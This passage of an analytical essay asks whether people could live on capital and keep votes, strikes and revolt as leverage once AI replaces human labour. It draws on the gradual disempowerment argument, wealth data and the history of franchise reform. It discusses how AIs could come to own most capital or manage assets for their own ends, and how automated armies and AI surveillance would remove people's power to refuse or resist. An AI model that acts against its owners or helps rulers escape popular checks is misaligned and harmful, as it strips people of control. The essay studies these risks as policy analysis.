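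This argument concerns humanity's total income. The post concedes that only "a small fraction of" humans own much capital, and a family without savings cannot buy food with dividends paid to other people.

### Who owns the capital now

The richest 1 percent of American households hold 32.5 percent of household wealth, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3 percent (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The bottom half held 2.5 percent at the end of 2024 (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Half of American Households Hold 97.5% of the National Wealth*). *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives dollar amounts for the top groups in the second quarter of 2026, and the rest of this table is calculated from those amounts.

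| Households | Number | Share of wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 137,000 | 15% | $204 million |
| Rest of the top 1% | 1.2 million | 17.5% | $26 million |
| Next 49% | 67 million | 65% | $1.8 million |
| Bottom half | 68 million | 2.3% | $62,000 |

The averages overstate the wealth of ordinary families because a few wealthy households raise each one. The shares are also approximate, because the Fed surveys families in detail only every three years and projects the results forward in between (*Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, Federal Reserve). But no plausible error would turn 2.3 percent into a large share.

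Companies would probably gain most from automation, and their ownership is even more concentrated. The bottom half held 1.1 percent of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Only 19 percent of families owned shares directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). More people own shares through pension accounts and funds, but 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in any form in 2022.

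That last figure comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. They compare these distributions using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

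### What a household could live on

Without wages or government support, a household's income is simply

**income = holdings × rate of return**

At a return of 5 percent, $20,000 yields $1,000 a year and $1 million yields $50,000. The average household in the bottom half would get about $3,100, and even that overstates the cash it would have to spend. Trammell and Patel note that about half of this group's wealth is in property, mostly their own homes. Owning a home saves them rent but doesn't give them cash for other expenses, such as groceries.

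Households in the middle fifth by income would do better. They own $516,000 on average, according to USAFacts' *How much wealth does the American middle class have?* (2026), which would yield almost $26,000 a year at 5 percent. But this group includes retired people with modest incomes and large savings, so a typical working family in it probably has much less.

Suppose a family needs $20,000 a year. At a 5 percent annual return, it would have to own $400,000 to live on income from capital alone. A family with $60,000 would have to spend its savings and run out in the fourth year.

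Full automation could raise returns a great deal, because investors could keep adding machines without running short of labour. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 percent. At 20 percent, our family would need only $100,000, and at 50 percent only $40,000. The $60,000 it started with would be enough at 50 percent, but only if the family still had it. If wages disappeared five years before returns rose, the family would have sold everything by then.

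Prices matter as much as returns, because land and other scarce things could get more expensive while AI made most goods cheaper. Suppose a family has $200,000 invested and spends $20,000 a year, half on things AI can make and half on scarce things such as housing. In the last three rows below, AI has cut the price of the things it can make by 80 percent.

| Return | Price of scarce things | Income | Cost of living | Left over |
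|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (before AI) | unchanged | $10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| 20% | unchanged | $40,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 |
| 20% | doubled | $40,000 | $22,000 | $18,000 |
| 20% | four times as high | $40,000 | $42,000 | −$2,000 |

A family with only $20,000 invested would get $4,000 at the higher return and fall short in every row.

It is hard to say how expensive land would become. Trammell and Patel report that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, with few signs of a rise, and they think the share could stay low for a long time. But if the economy grew tenfold and the share stayed at 5 percent, people would pay ten times as much for roughly the same land and minerals. Most of that might go on sites for power stations and factories, which needn't be where people live. Trammell and Patel point out that for the price of a median American house, you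 can buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They also expect ordinary houses to become a less important source of wealth, which would hurt homeowners but help families who need somewhere to live.

High returns can also be misleading when everybody else is getting them. If a household spends its entire return, its holdings stay the same while other people's grow, so it can afford less and less of whatever is scarce. To keep its share of total wealth, it can spend only

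**holdings × (rate of return − growth rate of total wealth)**

If capital returns 20 percent a year and total wealth grows by 15 percent, a family with $100,000 earns $20,000 but has to reinvest $15,000 to keep its share of total wealth. It can spend the remaining $5,000, the same amount it could spend with a 5 percent return in an economy that wasn't growing. It could instead spend the full $20,000 and live well on cheap manufactured goods, but rising rents would gradually use up its income.

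### Why small owners might fall behind

In 1915 people who owned stallions, livery stables or harness shops earned a return on that capital, but the returns soon disappeared. Someone who owned shares in a tractor company might have done very well over the next ten years, unless he had picked one of the many firms that failed. So people who hope to live on capital have to own the kind that will keep earning a return. A modest house is unpromising because it contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity.

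*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will solve the problem by investing on people's behalf. A co-author of the original *Gradual Disempowerment* paper replied in a comment that owning a representative share of an economy is difficult while technology is transforming it. An index fund holds companies that are already publicly listed, but much of the gain may go to firms that are not yet listed.

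Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that even a perfect adviser couldn't help most people in the United States and Canada invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. They had no legal way to do so, because the companies were private and securities law mostly restricts private shares to wealthier investors. Trammell and Patel found that private firms' share of American corporate capital had risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to assess. Small investors have to guess at the value of secretive companies that large investors can afford to examine.

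Ordinary people can buy shares in a private company once it goes public. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the form American companies file before selling shares to the public. But by the time a company goes public, its early investors have already had years of growth. People can also get a small stake in private companies indirectly, by buying shares in listed companies such as Microsoft that own part of them.

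Trammell and Patel's larger claim is that inequality would keep growing even after the transition. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less, just as a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with only two hands. The added capital also made workers more productive and raised their pay. In developed countries, capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40 percent, which suggests that capital and labor have mostly been complements.

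Once machines can use tools without workers, more capital no longer raises wages, and nothing automatically narrows the gap in wealth. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 15 percent a year and spends a third of that return, while another has $100,000, earns 10 percent and spends the whole return. The first family starts out 100 times as rich as the second and is more than 1,700 times as rich after 30 years. The second family still has its $100,000, but it has to compete with the first for land and political influence.

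Young people now usually start with little capital and build it by saving part of their wages. Even a displaced sharecropper who reached Chicago with nothing could save from his pay. Without wages, families that own no capital would lose this way of getting some, and a child's prospects would depend almost entirely on how much the parents had and how much they passed on. Trammell and Patel say a family that spent its fortune could probably never recover.

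The same applies to countries. For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest because they had plenty of workers, who became far more productive with imported equipment. If machines didn't need workers, poor countries would lose that advantage, and each country's income would depend roughly on the capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help some poor countries, but they account for 5 percent of world income, which is too little to make up the difference. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of those in South Africa.

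All this depends on the assumption that capital can replace labour almost completely. In a reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputed the claims that labour's share would go to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. If enough buyers still wanted human work, people without capital could earn something and save from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some are false or absurd.

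The wealth gap at the very top has widened recently, but this is not a test of the theory, because most people still earn wages. The top 0.1 percent's wealth more than doubled between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew by 68 percent. More than half of the top group's assets are in shares and mutual funds, which rose with AI and technology companies. Eric Zwick, a Chicago economist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks this may reflect temporary shocks rather than a deep change in the economy. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found moderate increases in income and wealth for most families lower down, though more families were in financial stress.

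Living on shares is also riskier than living on a steady wage. A worker can wait for a crash to pass, but somebody who sells shares to buy food has to sell more of them when prices are low. Shares made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, more than at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

### Whether owners would keep what they own

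A share is a claim that other people have to honour. The company has to pay the dividend, and if it doesn't, a court has to rule against it and officials have to enforce the ruling. Land likewise belongs to its owner only as long as others respect or enforce the title.

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper's co-author said people would rely more on the state's protection of their property once they stopped working. The post's author answered that property already depends completely on the state. Another commenter replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension might starve. So the protection may be no weaker than before, but a single failure would do far more damage.

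The European aristocracy is a gentler precedent. In a separate discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, a critic observed that aristocrats lost influence as industry grew, yet many lived no worse than before because the whole economy was getting richer. He thought people could likewise lose power relative to AIs and still prosper by trading with them. When asked what people could offer in trade, he suggested land, businesses and investments, and compared their owners to retirees who live well without working.

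British landowners fit this description quite well. Their estates became a smaller part of the economy, but growing towns needed their land and factories needed the coal beneath it. They also held seats in Parliament for most of the time their economic importance was declining. Cheap imported grain cut their rents from the 1870s, and heavier inheritance taxes later led many families to sell. But these losses took generations, and the families usually had some wealth left.

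Other groups did much worse after losing their function. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, whose skill with a sword was no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Samurai families had lived on stipends paid in rice. In 1876 the new government, which now had a conscript army, replaced the stipends with bonds that paid less, and inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. Some samurai rebelled the next year and lost to the conscripts.

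French nobles lost their feudal dues in the Revolution, and many who fled abroad also lost their land. Some readers of the forum post objected to a comparison with kings for a similar reason, since England's kings gave up their power after one had been executed and another deposed, which was not a comfortable transition.

Carvalho considers colonised peoples the closest precedent for his worst case, mainly because of what colonialism did to their societies. Their loss of property is also relevant. In 1887 the US Congress began dividing reservations into family plots with individual titles. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres, because the government sold "surplus" land to settlers and families lost plots through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud. Settlers wanted the land far more than they needed its owners' work, and most Native Americans could not vote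 for much of that period.

British landowners and Native Americans both had legal titles to valuable land, but only the landowners helped write the laws governing those titles. A samurai's stipend was easier to take away than a landowner's estate, since the government only had to stop paying it. These few cases can't establish a rule, and each has other explanations, but they suggest that property is safest when its owners have influence over whoever enforces their rights.

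Retired people are the most encouraging example because there are so many of them and most keep their property. CBS News reported in *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* that American households headed by someone aged 75 or over had a median wealth of $504,000 in 2025, the highest of any age group. But retired people vote, and workers have a strong interest in protecting retirees' savings and pensions because they expect to be old themselves. The owners of an automated economy wouldn't expect to become poor, so they would have less reason to protect the poor.

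AIs that could own property would be a different threat. Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and it grows by 10 percent a year after their spending, while AIs own 1 percent and theirs grows by 20 percent. The AIs would own half of everything after about 53 years, without taking anything from anyone. The post's author sees no reason why competition would require AIs to own capital, since a person could let an AI run his investments and keep the profits. That seems right as long as the AI works for him. If it served its own ends, or those of the company that made it, he might own the money in name but have little say over it. The paper's co-author gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, which collects taxes in the king's name even though the king does not decide how to spend them.

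According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine, as Trammell and Patel do, that AI could become powerful enough to do everything while property laws remain stable. If he is right, even people with large fortunes would be insecure, and small savers could hardly count on doing better.

### Ways to spread ownership

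A public wealth fund would own shares for everyone and pay each household the same dividend. Alaska already does this on a small scale with its oil money. Replacing wages would require a much larger fund, since paying $20,000 to each of America's 137 million households would cost about $2.7 trillion a year.

| Return on the fund | Size needed | Share of current household wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $55 trillion | 29% |
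| 10% | $27 trillion | 15% |
| 20% | $14 trillion | 7% |

A fund could start with much less and grow by reinvesting its returns. It would need to buy a broad range of assets, including private companies, before automation made them expensive. Governments also raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so money to buy shares would be easiest to find while people were still working. Alaska had an advantage because the state already owned land with oil and didn't have to buy it. The fund would also need rules to stop a government from spending the capital or ending some people's payments, since its dividends, like a samurai's stipend, would depend on the state keeping its promise.

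Capital grants would give people assets. A 2025 federal law provides $1,000 in an investment account for American children born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5 percent annual return, that becomes about $2,400 in 18 years and then yields $120 a year. At 20 percent, it becomes almost $27,000 and yields $5,300 a year. A grant like this could be useful if the child receives it well before returns rise, but it would do little for a 40-year-old who lost her job next year.

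Grants also need protection against early sale. A family that has lost its wages may have to sell its shares to pay the rent, just as many Native American families lost the plots the government had assigned them. Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on how fast people may spend their capital might be necessary, like the rule that stops people drawing their Social Security pension while they are young. But such a limit can also leave somebody hungry this year, so the grant has to be large enough to live on or come with other support.

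Trammell and Patel would pay for redistribution mainly with a tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. They think such a tax would be easier to justify than today's taxes in one respect, because governments would no longer have to reward hard work. But it would discourage saving, which would slow growth more than it does now, and owners could move their money abroad.

Higher returns would make that escape faster. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by putting all his new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country would take around a decade to hold twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one. At 100 percent, it would take less than a year. Countries would therefore need to agree on a tax before the machines arrived, and a country that refused might grow so fast that the others could no longer put pressure on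 it. Trammell and Patel admit they see no obvious solution.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about taxing inheritance. People seem to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and around half of what they leave is savings they didn't live long enough to use. A tax on large inheritances would thus discourage saving less than a yearly tax on capital. It could fund what Trammell and Patel call a "baby bonus" for children who inherit little. This would work slowly, because the money becomes available only when rich people die.

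A tax on land and natural resources avoids the problem of capital flight because owners can't move land overseas. The tax can't raise more than these resources earn, which is about 5 percent of total income. Trammell and Patel conclude that this is too little to limit inequality, but it could still prevent poverty. If the economy grew tenfold and the tax took nearly all of that 5 percent, an equal payout would give every person about half of today's average income. Governments would need to separate the value of land accurately from that of the buildings on it, and people in a poor country would benefit only if their government could tax foreign owners.

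Other measures would help small investors earn the same returns as large ones. Governments could make it easier for companies to go public, or let banks pool small deposits and take more risk in investing them. These changes would help a family with $60,000, but not the quarter of Americans who, by Trammell and Patel's figures, have no wealth or more debts than assets.

Timing also matters politically. Carvalho thinks the rich would have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer needed anybody's labour. If so, a fund or a grant would be much easier to set up while employers still needed workers.

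## Whether votes and the power to resist outlast the need for workers

A public wealth fund pays people only as long as the government keeps its promise, and voters can remove a government that breaks it. Leontief counted on this when he wrote that people, unlike horses, can vote. Horses never had votes, so their case shows how a group without votes fared when its owners stopped needing it. Only human history can help answer whether people would keep the votes they already have, and whether governments would still listen to them.

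### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why governments, markets and cultures mostly give people things they want. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't run without people. A government that starved its population would soon run out of taxpayers and soldiers, whatever its constitution allowed. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

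Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and companies would start making what the new recipients wanted.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief or custom has needed people to hold it and teach it to others, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can also write, recommend and pass on ideas, so a harmful ideology could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared.

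The state needs people to pay taxes, fight, police the streets and run the courts, and any of them can refuse. With AI, the state could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and use machines for much of the policing and fighting. Software could also draft and interpret laws, perhaps making them too complicated for citizens to understand.

These institutions may not keep each other in check. A government could tax AI companies and support people who had lost their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying for lighter taxes, which would make them richer still. Each company and government hands over more work to AI because it would otherwise fall behind its rivals, so all this could happen without any AI plotting against people.

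Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, and a worse one, in which they can't afford land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy like that to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems the animals neither understand nor influence. Streetcar horses lived roughly this way in 1890, when their owners still needed them.

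*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A decade of lost influence would not meet that condition if voters could still reverse the loss at the next election.

In his August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He thinks competition between countries spread democracy because educated citizens with a say in government made a country richer and stronger in war. He estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, a figure that also covers a faster takeover by AI.

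*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes, elections and revolts might interrupt that advance, so whether the assumption holds depends on how well they would still work.

Duvenaud's history also needs a qualification, because workers can be needed without having rights or the vote. Planters in the American South needed enslaved workers but gave them no rights, and later needed sharecroppers but kept most of them from voting. Being needed kept these people fed, as it did horses, but people usually won the vote only when they could refuse or threaten something.

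### Why rulers gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich men who governed nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote for fear of revolution. In their account, the rulers' promise to share their wealth was believable only if poorer people could vote to tax them.

In this model, the poor can revolt successfully only in some years, such as during a slump. The rulers can buy them off in those years, but have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. The poor know this, so they don't trust promises of future payments. Giving them the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes themselves, even in years when a revolt would fail.

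Suppose a poor family has an income of 100 a year, and an elected government would give it another 40. A revolt would leave it with 120 a year, after allowing for the damage. If people care about the future almost as much as the present, the rulers have to give up power when

**income + (share of years with a threat × transfer) < value of a revolt < income + transfer**

The left side is what the family gets on average if the rulers pay only when they fear a revolt. The right side is what it gets in a democracy, which must be more than it would get by revolting, or giving people the vote would not prevent a revolt.

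| Years in which a revolt could succeed | Most the family gets if rulers pay only in those years | What the rulers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 104 | Grant the vote, because 104 is less than 120 |
| 8 in 10 | 132 | Keep power and pay |
| None | 100 | Concede nothing |

Rulers who face a constant threat from the poor can avoid granting the vote, because poor people who can frighten them nearly every year can also expect to be paid nearly every year. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Its rulers set up a welfare state in the 1880s and kept control of the government. All adult men could vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers.

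Britain fits the top row of the table. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that the purpose of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The law passed the next year after riots across the country, though it still left the great majority of people without a vote. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote further, but the country was calm and the House of Commons saw no need. Then the economy slumped sharply, and in July 1866 there were riots in Hyde Park. The following year Parliament increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

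In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the theory that governments extend the vote when they fear revolution, using data from across Europe between 1820 and 1938. Because they couldn't measure a government's fear directly, they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, assuming that news of one would alarm rulers and encourage rebels nearby. One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with 75 percent higher odds of a voting reform.

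Countries that were about to reform anyway might also have been more exposed to trouble abroad. Aidt and Jensen measured several differences between countries, including income, education and war. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as all the measured ones to explain away the whole result. Fear of revolution was probably a major cause of reform, though there were others. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties helped, especially in winning votes for women.

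Acemoglu and Robinson's original model doesn't show whether people would keep the vote once they had it, because it assumes that rulers can't take it back. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them with a law of 1850. Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

Acemoglu and Robinson's later work allows for coups. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining why they shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives some reasons why democracies nevertheless tend to last. People with votes build parties and unions that they would fight to keep, and they gain more control over the army. The Academy adds that all 27 countries that were democracies in 1920 were still democracies in 2020, but Germany was not one throughout that period. Its democracy collapsed in 1933 and returned only after the country had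 lost a war.

### Armies and the vote

Governments also needed people to fight. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, examined whether conscription led to wider voting rights. They used records going back to the Napoleonic Wars and looked only at countries where some men still lacked the vote. This is the chance they estimated that such a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year:

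| | In peacetime | During a war |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

The percentages are rough because they are based on 47 extensions of the vote. But the gap between 11.9 percent and the other figures is too wide to attribute to chance, and it remains after controlling for income, growth, inequality and city size.

Governments may have given men the vote in return for risking their lives, or because they feared a mass of trained soldiers coming home angry. If fear were the reason, conscription should also have led to other democratic reforms, especially just after wars, but Ingesson and colleagues found no sign of that. Nor did conscription make countries more likely to pass separate reforms giving women the vote. The pattern looks more like an exchange of votes for service. In 1917, for instance, when Canada needed more men for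 the trenches and conscription was unpopular, it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses.

This supports Duvenaud's claim that need helped people win the vote, but it doesn't show that they lose the vote when the need ends. Soldiers had won the vote in return for service, yet no one lost it when Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 or when the United States ended its draft in 1973. But both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and AI might end those needs too.

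### Governments that live on oil

Rentier states, which get most of their money from oil or another resource, come closest to not needing their people's taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as a warning of what AI could do, and describes most people in such countries as living in abject poverty. That description fits Saudi Arabia and Oman poorly. Their governments have long given citizens cheap fuel, free health care and public-sector jobs, but little say in how the country is run.

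The Gulf states complicate the argument in another way. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there and have no vote. Citizens are treated far better, even though the economy needs their work less. Rulers presumably need citizens' loyalty, which has little to do with their labour.

Political scientists have argued for years about whether oil keeps dictators in power. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that most studies compared countries with oil to countries without it. Those countries differ in many other ways, some of which might explain both the oil industry and the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources. Some of their results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

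In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis on the same data. Michael Ross had written some of the studies that Haber and Menaldo were criticising. Andersen and Ross pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that until about 1970 a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. If oil helps dictators by raising government revenue, it should have helped them little before the 1970s and much more afterwards.

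From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as those without it. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as those with the most oil.

Haber and Menaldo had also studied 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that this reliance had done no political harm in 45 of them, since most became somewhat more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that this was like testing a drug only on patients who took it. Democracy was spreading in most of the world, but it spread much less in countries with oil.

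Their reply is convincing, and the period after 1980 is more relevant here because the worry about AI is that governments will collect the money directly. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say that scholars still disagree about whether a general "curse" exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

People who already live in a democracy have more reason for hope. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark studied democracies and dictatorships separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on natural resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, an effect that built up over the years, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, Canada and Britain all had firm democratic institutions before they found most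 of their oil, and voters could watch what the government did with the money.

These are old and wealthy democracies, which might have survived almost any shock. Guyana is a harder test, because its institutions were fragile when it discovered enormous offshore oil fields. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, the oil money has not fundamentally changed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts, though the boom is still recent.

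If revenue from AI works like revenue from oil, it matters a great deal whether people have the vote before the money arrives. But Wiens and colleagues had only 72 cases of a democracy turning into a dictatorship, so they could have missed a modest effect. And Norway's oil did not replace Norwegians, because the country still needed them to teach, nurse, build ships and serve in the police.

### Pensioners vote and mostly do not work

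Tens of millions of Americans have retired for good and receive monthly Social Security payments. The law treats shares as their owner's property, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1960, in *Flemming v. Nestor*, that workers have no property right to their future Social Security benefits and that Congress may change them. Congress has still been very careful about doing so. When the system ran short of money in 1983, Congress raised the retirement age, but not for people who were already close to retiring.

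British pensioners showed their political strength more recently. In 2024 the new government took a winter fuel payment away from around ten million of them. The cut became one of its least popular decisions, and in 2025 ministers restored the payment to most of those who had lost it.

People can stop working and still get money from the state year after year, as pensioners do, though it is hard to know why. Pensioners vote in large numbers, but they also have children who would otherwise have to support them, and workers expect to need pensions themselves.

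Looking at voters whose position most workers don't expect to share can help separate these reasons. In every year but one since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. From 2016 they froze most working-age benefits for four years while prices rose. The claimants could vote too, but the vote alone did not protect them very well. They were less likely to turn out than pensioners, and many other voters thought they ought to be working.

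If AI took most jobs, people without work would be most of the electorate. On this point the pensioner comparison may be too gloomy, because a majority can vote itself an income without persuading anybody else. Duvenaud doubts that this majority would stay united. He said that when everyone lives on payments from the same pot, claimants are like baby birds cheeping for food, and what one gets another loses. Each group would have a reason to argue that the others deserved less. He admitted that this changes if people can get the pot enlarged.

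A majority also needs a government able to carry out what the majority voted for. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected foreign creditors' terms for lending the country more money. Eight days later the government accepted similar terms, including more cuts to pensions. The votes were counted honestly, but the government needed the creditors' money. A government that relied on a few AI companies for its revenue might be in the same position whenever its voters and those companies disagreed.

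### What AI does to strikes

Strikes would lose all their force if machines could do everything the strikers do, but that force may not decline steadily before then.

Suppose 100 dockers move 100 containers a day, and machines then take over four-fifths of the work. If nothing can leave the port without the remaining 20 dockers, those 20 can stop all 100 containers, and each has five times the leverage he had before. If the machines can keep going without them, a strike stops only 20 containers. Once machines can do all the work, a strike stops none. Lorry drivers gained leverage after 1920 because lorries could not run without them. Technicians who keep data centres and power stations running could have the same kind of leverage for some years.

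The 80 dockers who have already lost their jobs can't strike. They could boycott the company's customers, but a boycott works only if the people in it have money to withhold. Those who still have leverage would have to use it on behalf of everyone else for it to help the people displaced first.

### What AI does to revolt

Duvenaud expects people without work to turn to protest, because it would be their only remaining means of influence. Governments can tolerate roadblocks and sit-ins today because most people have to be at work in the morning. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do, a state that freely allowed such protests would collapse, so it would crack down. It would also have less reason for restraint, since it would no longer need people to move around freely and do their jobs.

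Wiblin saw a tension in this, because people would be losing political power just when they had more time to make trouble and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud agreed, and said this would provoke the crackdown.

Aidt and Jensen's model helps to sort out who would win. In it, people revolt if

**chance of success × gain from winning > cost of trying**

AI both strengthens and weakens a family's incentive to revolt. A family that has lost its wages has more to gain from a revolution than one with a good job. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it early, which would lower a revolt's chance of success. In these invented figures, a family loses 5 by trying to revolt, mostly from the risk of prison or injury.

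| Family's situation | Gain from winning | Chance of success | Expected gain | Does it revolt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has wages | 20 | 10% | 2 | No |
| Has lost its wages | 90 | 10% | 9 | Yes |
| Has lost its wages and faces AI policing | 90 | 2% | 1.8 | No |

Rulers would be in most danger during the period in the middle row, when many people have lost their jobs and the police are still mostly human. They would also be most willing then to make lasting concessions, by the same reasoning that led rulers to extend the vote in the nineteenth century.

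Rulers can fight instead of sharing power. In Aidt and Jensen's model, they share power only if repression would cost them more than they expect to lose under democracy. If democracy would cost them 500 and putting down a revolt would cost 800, they share power. If machines bring the cost of repression down to 200, they fight. Full automation could also make repression more attractive by raising the 500, because voters with no wages would want much higher taxes.

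### What AI does to refusal

Repression has been difficult partly because people have to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues write that even a totalitarian state needs human police and soldiers, and can't mistreat their families too badly. French officers tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s but failed because conscripts would not obey them.

Such refusals are less common than one might hope. Conscripts helped carry out Chile's 1973 coup, and Argentina had conscription during three coups against elected governments. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no safer from coups than those without. Soldiers who might individually want to refuse have trouble agreeing to do it together, and the officers are professionals even in conscript armies. So AI would remove a safeguard that often failed but still had some value, because a ruler could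 never be sure in advance whether his troops would obey.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes why armies are likely to give up human control. Commanders who compare people with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems will conclude that the machines should take over, and refusing to adopt them may look irresponsible if rival countries are adopting them. The paper discusses whether an AI that controls dangerous weapons could ever be allowed to disobey as a human can. It suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces.

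The suggestion is in each country's interest, because an enemy officer who hesitates before launching a missile protects the people it is aimed at. Compliance would be hard to check, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a person or a program will give the final approval.

A ruler with an automated army would still depend on the people who build and maintain it. But he might need the loyalty of only a few thousand engineers, where his predecessor needed that of several hundred thousand soldiers, and a few thousand people are much easier to pay and watch. Engineers could also train the machines to refuse unlawful orders, but that protection would depend on the people who did the training and would last only until somebody retrained the machines.

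Rulers have sometimes held back technology that threatened them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is one reason Russia and Austria-Hungary were slow to industrialise. Machines that obey a ruler would strengthen his position, so he would have no such reason to delay them.

### Can voters act before they lose influence?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies most directly to Kulveit and colleagues. It proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", through which AI agents could act and hold assets. It answers the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". They could tax what AI earns and redistribute the money, perhaps mainly to those who lost their jobs.

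This is true at present. Democracies have also restrained profitable practices despite foreign competition, as when they banned child labour in factories. But Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, until a vote no longer changes much, even if no one abolishes elections. Duvenaud expects candidates to promise that people will keep their jobs, win, and then find that they can't slow automation without falling behind other countries.

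Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "captured democracy" for elections that leave a small elite in charge of the economy. Their example is the American South after the Civil War. Formerly enslaved men gained the vote, and landowners responded by putting more effort into other kinds of power, including intimidation and laws that made it hard for workers to leave. The plantation system survived. The landowners eventually got rid of most of the Black vote too, but legal rights had lost much of their force well before then.

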